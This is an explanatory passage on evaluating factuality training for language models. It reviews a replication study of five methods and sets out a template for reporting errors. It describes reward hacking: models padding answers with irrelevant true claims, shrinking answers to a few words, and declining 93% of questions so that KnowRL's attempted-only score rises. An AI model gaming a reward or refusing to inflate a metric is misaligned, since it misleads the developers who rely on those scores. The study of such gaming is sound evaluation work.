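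A metric that passes these tests may still fail once developers use it to train models. A model can learn to raise the score without improving what it is meant to measure, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Amatya and colleagues looked for reward hacking in five published methods for training models to be more factual: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH.

Amatya and colleagues first tried to reproduce each method in its original setting, but could not fully reproduce any of them. FLAME's gain in accurate biographies held up, but the results did not support its claim that the training didn't reduce helpfulness. FactAlign's published model gained 2.7 points over its starting model, whereas a version they trained without part of the original data lost 2.6 points.

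They then applied all five methods to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and tested the results in the same way. The first four columns of numbers come from about 490 biographies scored with VeriScore. The last column shows accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | Claims per biography | Precision | Precision with relevance filter | F1@20 with relevance filter | TruthfulQA |
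|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% | 17.0% |

No method improved results substantially. FAITH had the highest precision only because its biographies had shrunk to about three words. Its training used short answers to short questions, and the model then gave short answers on every other task too. FactGRPO's F1 with the relevance filter was 1.7 points above the untrained model's, a small but statistically significant gain, while its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell by 18 points.

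KnowRL shows how refusals can distort a score. Its reward gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. In a test of 500 short factual questions, models were scored only on the questions they attempted. KnowRL's published model scored 5.7%, up from 2.0% for the model it started from, even though its number of correct answers fell from nine to two. It had declined 93% of the 500 questions.

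FactGRPO's main reward is S ÷ (1 + T), where S is the number of true claims and T is the total number of claims. This is factual precision with 1 added to the denominator. An answer with 12 claims, all true, earns 12 ÷ 13 = 0.92, and adding 30 true but irrelevant claims raises this to 42 ÷ 43 = 0.98. When someone asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do and named some famous ones. That answer earned 0.93. A separate term in the reward was meant to encourage relevance, but it was too small to matter.

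This shows that the reward can be gamed, but not that the model learned to do so in training. FactGRPO's model included irrelevant true claims in 36% of its biographies, the lowest share among the methods that produced long biographies. Amatya and colleagues also ran only about a tenth of the published training steps, and longer training might have had a stronger effect.

Changes to the scoring made more difference than any of the training methods. For models that wrote long answers, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on a broader set of questions. Checking biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points and moved two methods from below the untrained model to above it. In FactAlign's original tests, switching to Wikipedia had little effect, but those tests used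 better-documented subjects and searched all of Wikipedia. Changing K, the target number of claims, could move F1@K by more than 10 points for identical answers.

Two authors checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed on 78% of claims (kappa 0.50). Where they agreed, VeriScore matched their label 84% of the time (kappa 0.65). It was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If those shares held for every claim, the untrained model's precision on biographies would be about 57%, not 35%. The relevance filter also removed too many claims. The authors agreed with 99% of its decisions to keep a claim but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. The true effect of irrelevant claims is therefore probably smaller than the drops of 4 to 15 points.

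The study's main limitation is its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is small and old. A larger model might learn more from the same rewards. Amatya and colleagues also trained each method only once, usually for less time than the original researchers, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Their results are good evidence that published gains may not carry over to a new setting, but weaker evidence that the methods can't work. Developers who train on one factuality score should measure progress with a different one, and report how often the model declines to answer and how many claims it makes.

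### The figures to report

For answers A and B, the results look like this:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Wait | Repay now |
| Loss to a user who follows it | £451 | £0 |
| Materially misleading claims | 1 | 0 |
| Logical errors that support the advice | 0 | 0 |
| Other logical errors | 1 | 0 |
| Vital precision | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| Vital recall | 3/4 | 4/4 |
| False claims that don't affect the decision | 2 | 3 |
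| Padding | 6 of 20 claims (30%) | 5 of 20 claims (25%) |
| Factual precision, all claims | 85% | 85% |
| Factual precision without padding | 79% | 80% |
| Severity points (weights 1, 5 and 25) | 27 | 3 |

For a whole system, the rows for misleading claims and logical errors should give answer-level rates, each with the number of answers, the flagged rate, the corrected rate and an interval. The padding row should have separate figures for answers with and without a misleading claim. The report should also include the share of questions the system declined.

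Below the table, the report should describe the reader the graders had in mind and name the evidence source, the claim extractor and the exact version of any model grader. It should also give the kappa, sensitivity and specificity for each fault. The count of materially misleading claims is the first error count on which A and B differ, so the kappa for those claims should appear right beside it. A kappa of 0.9 for factual precision doesn't show that graders agreed on which claims were materially misleading.
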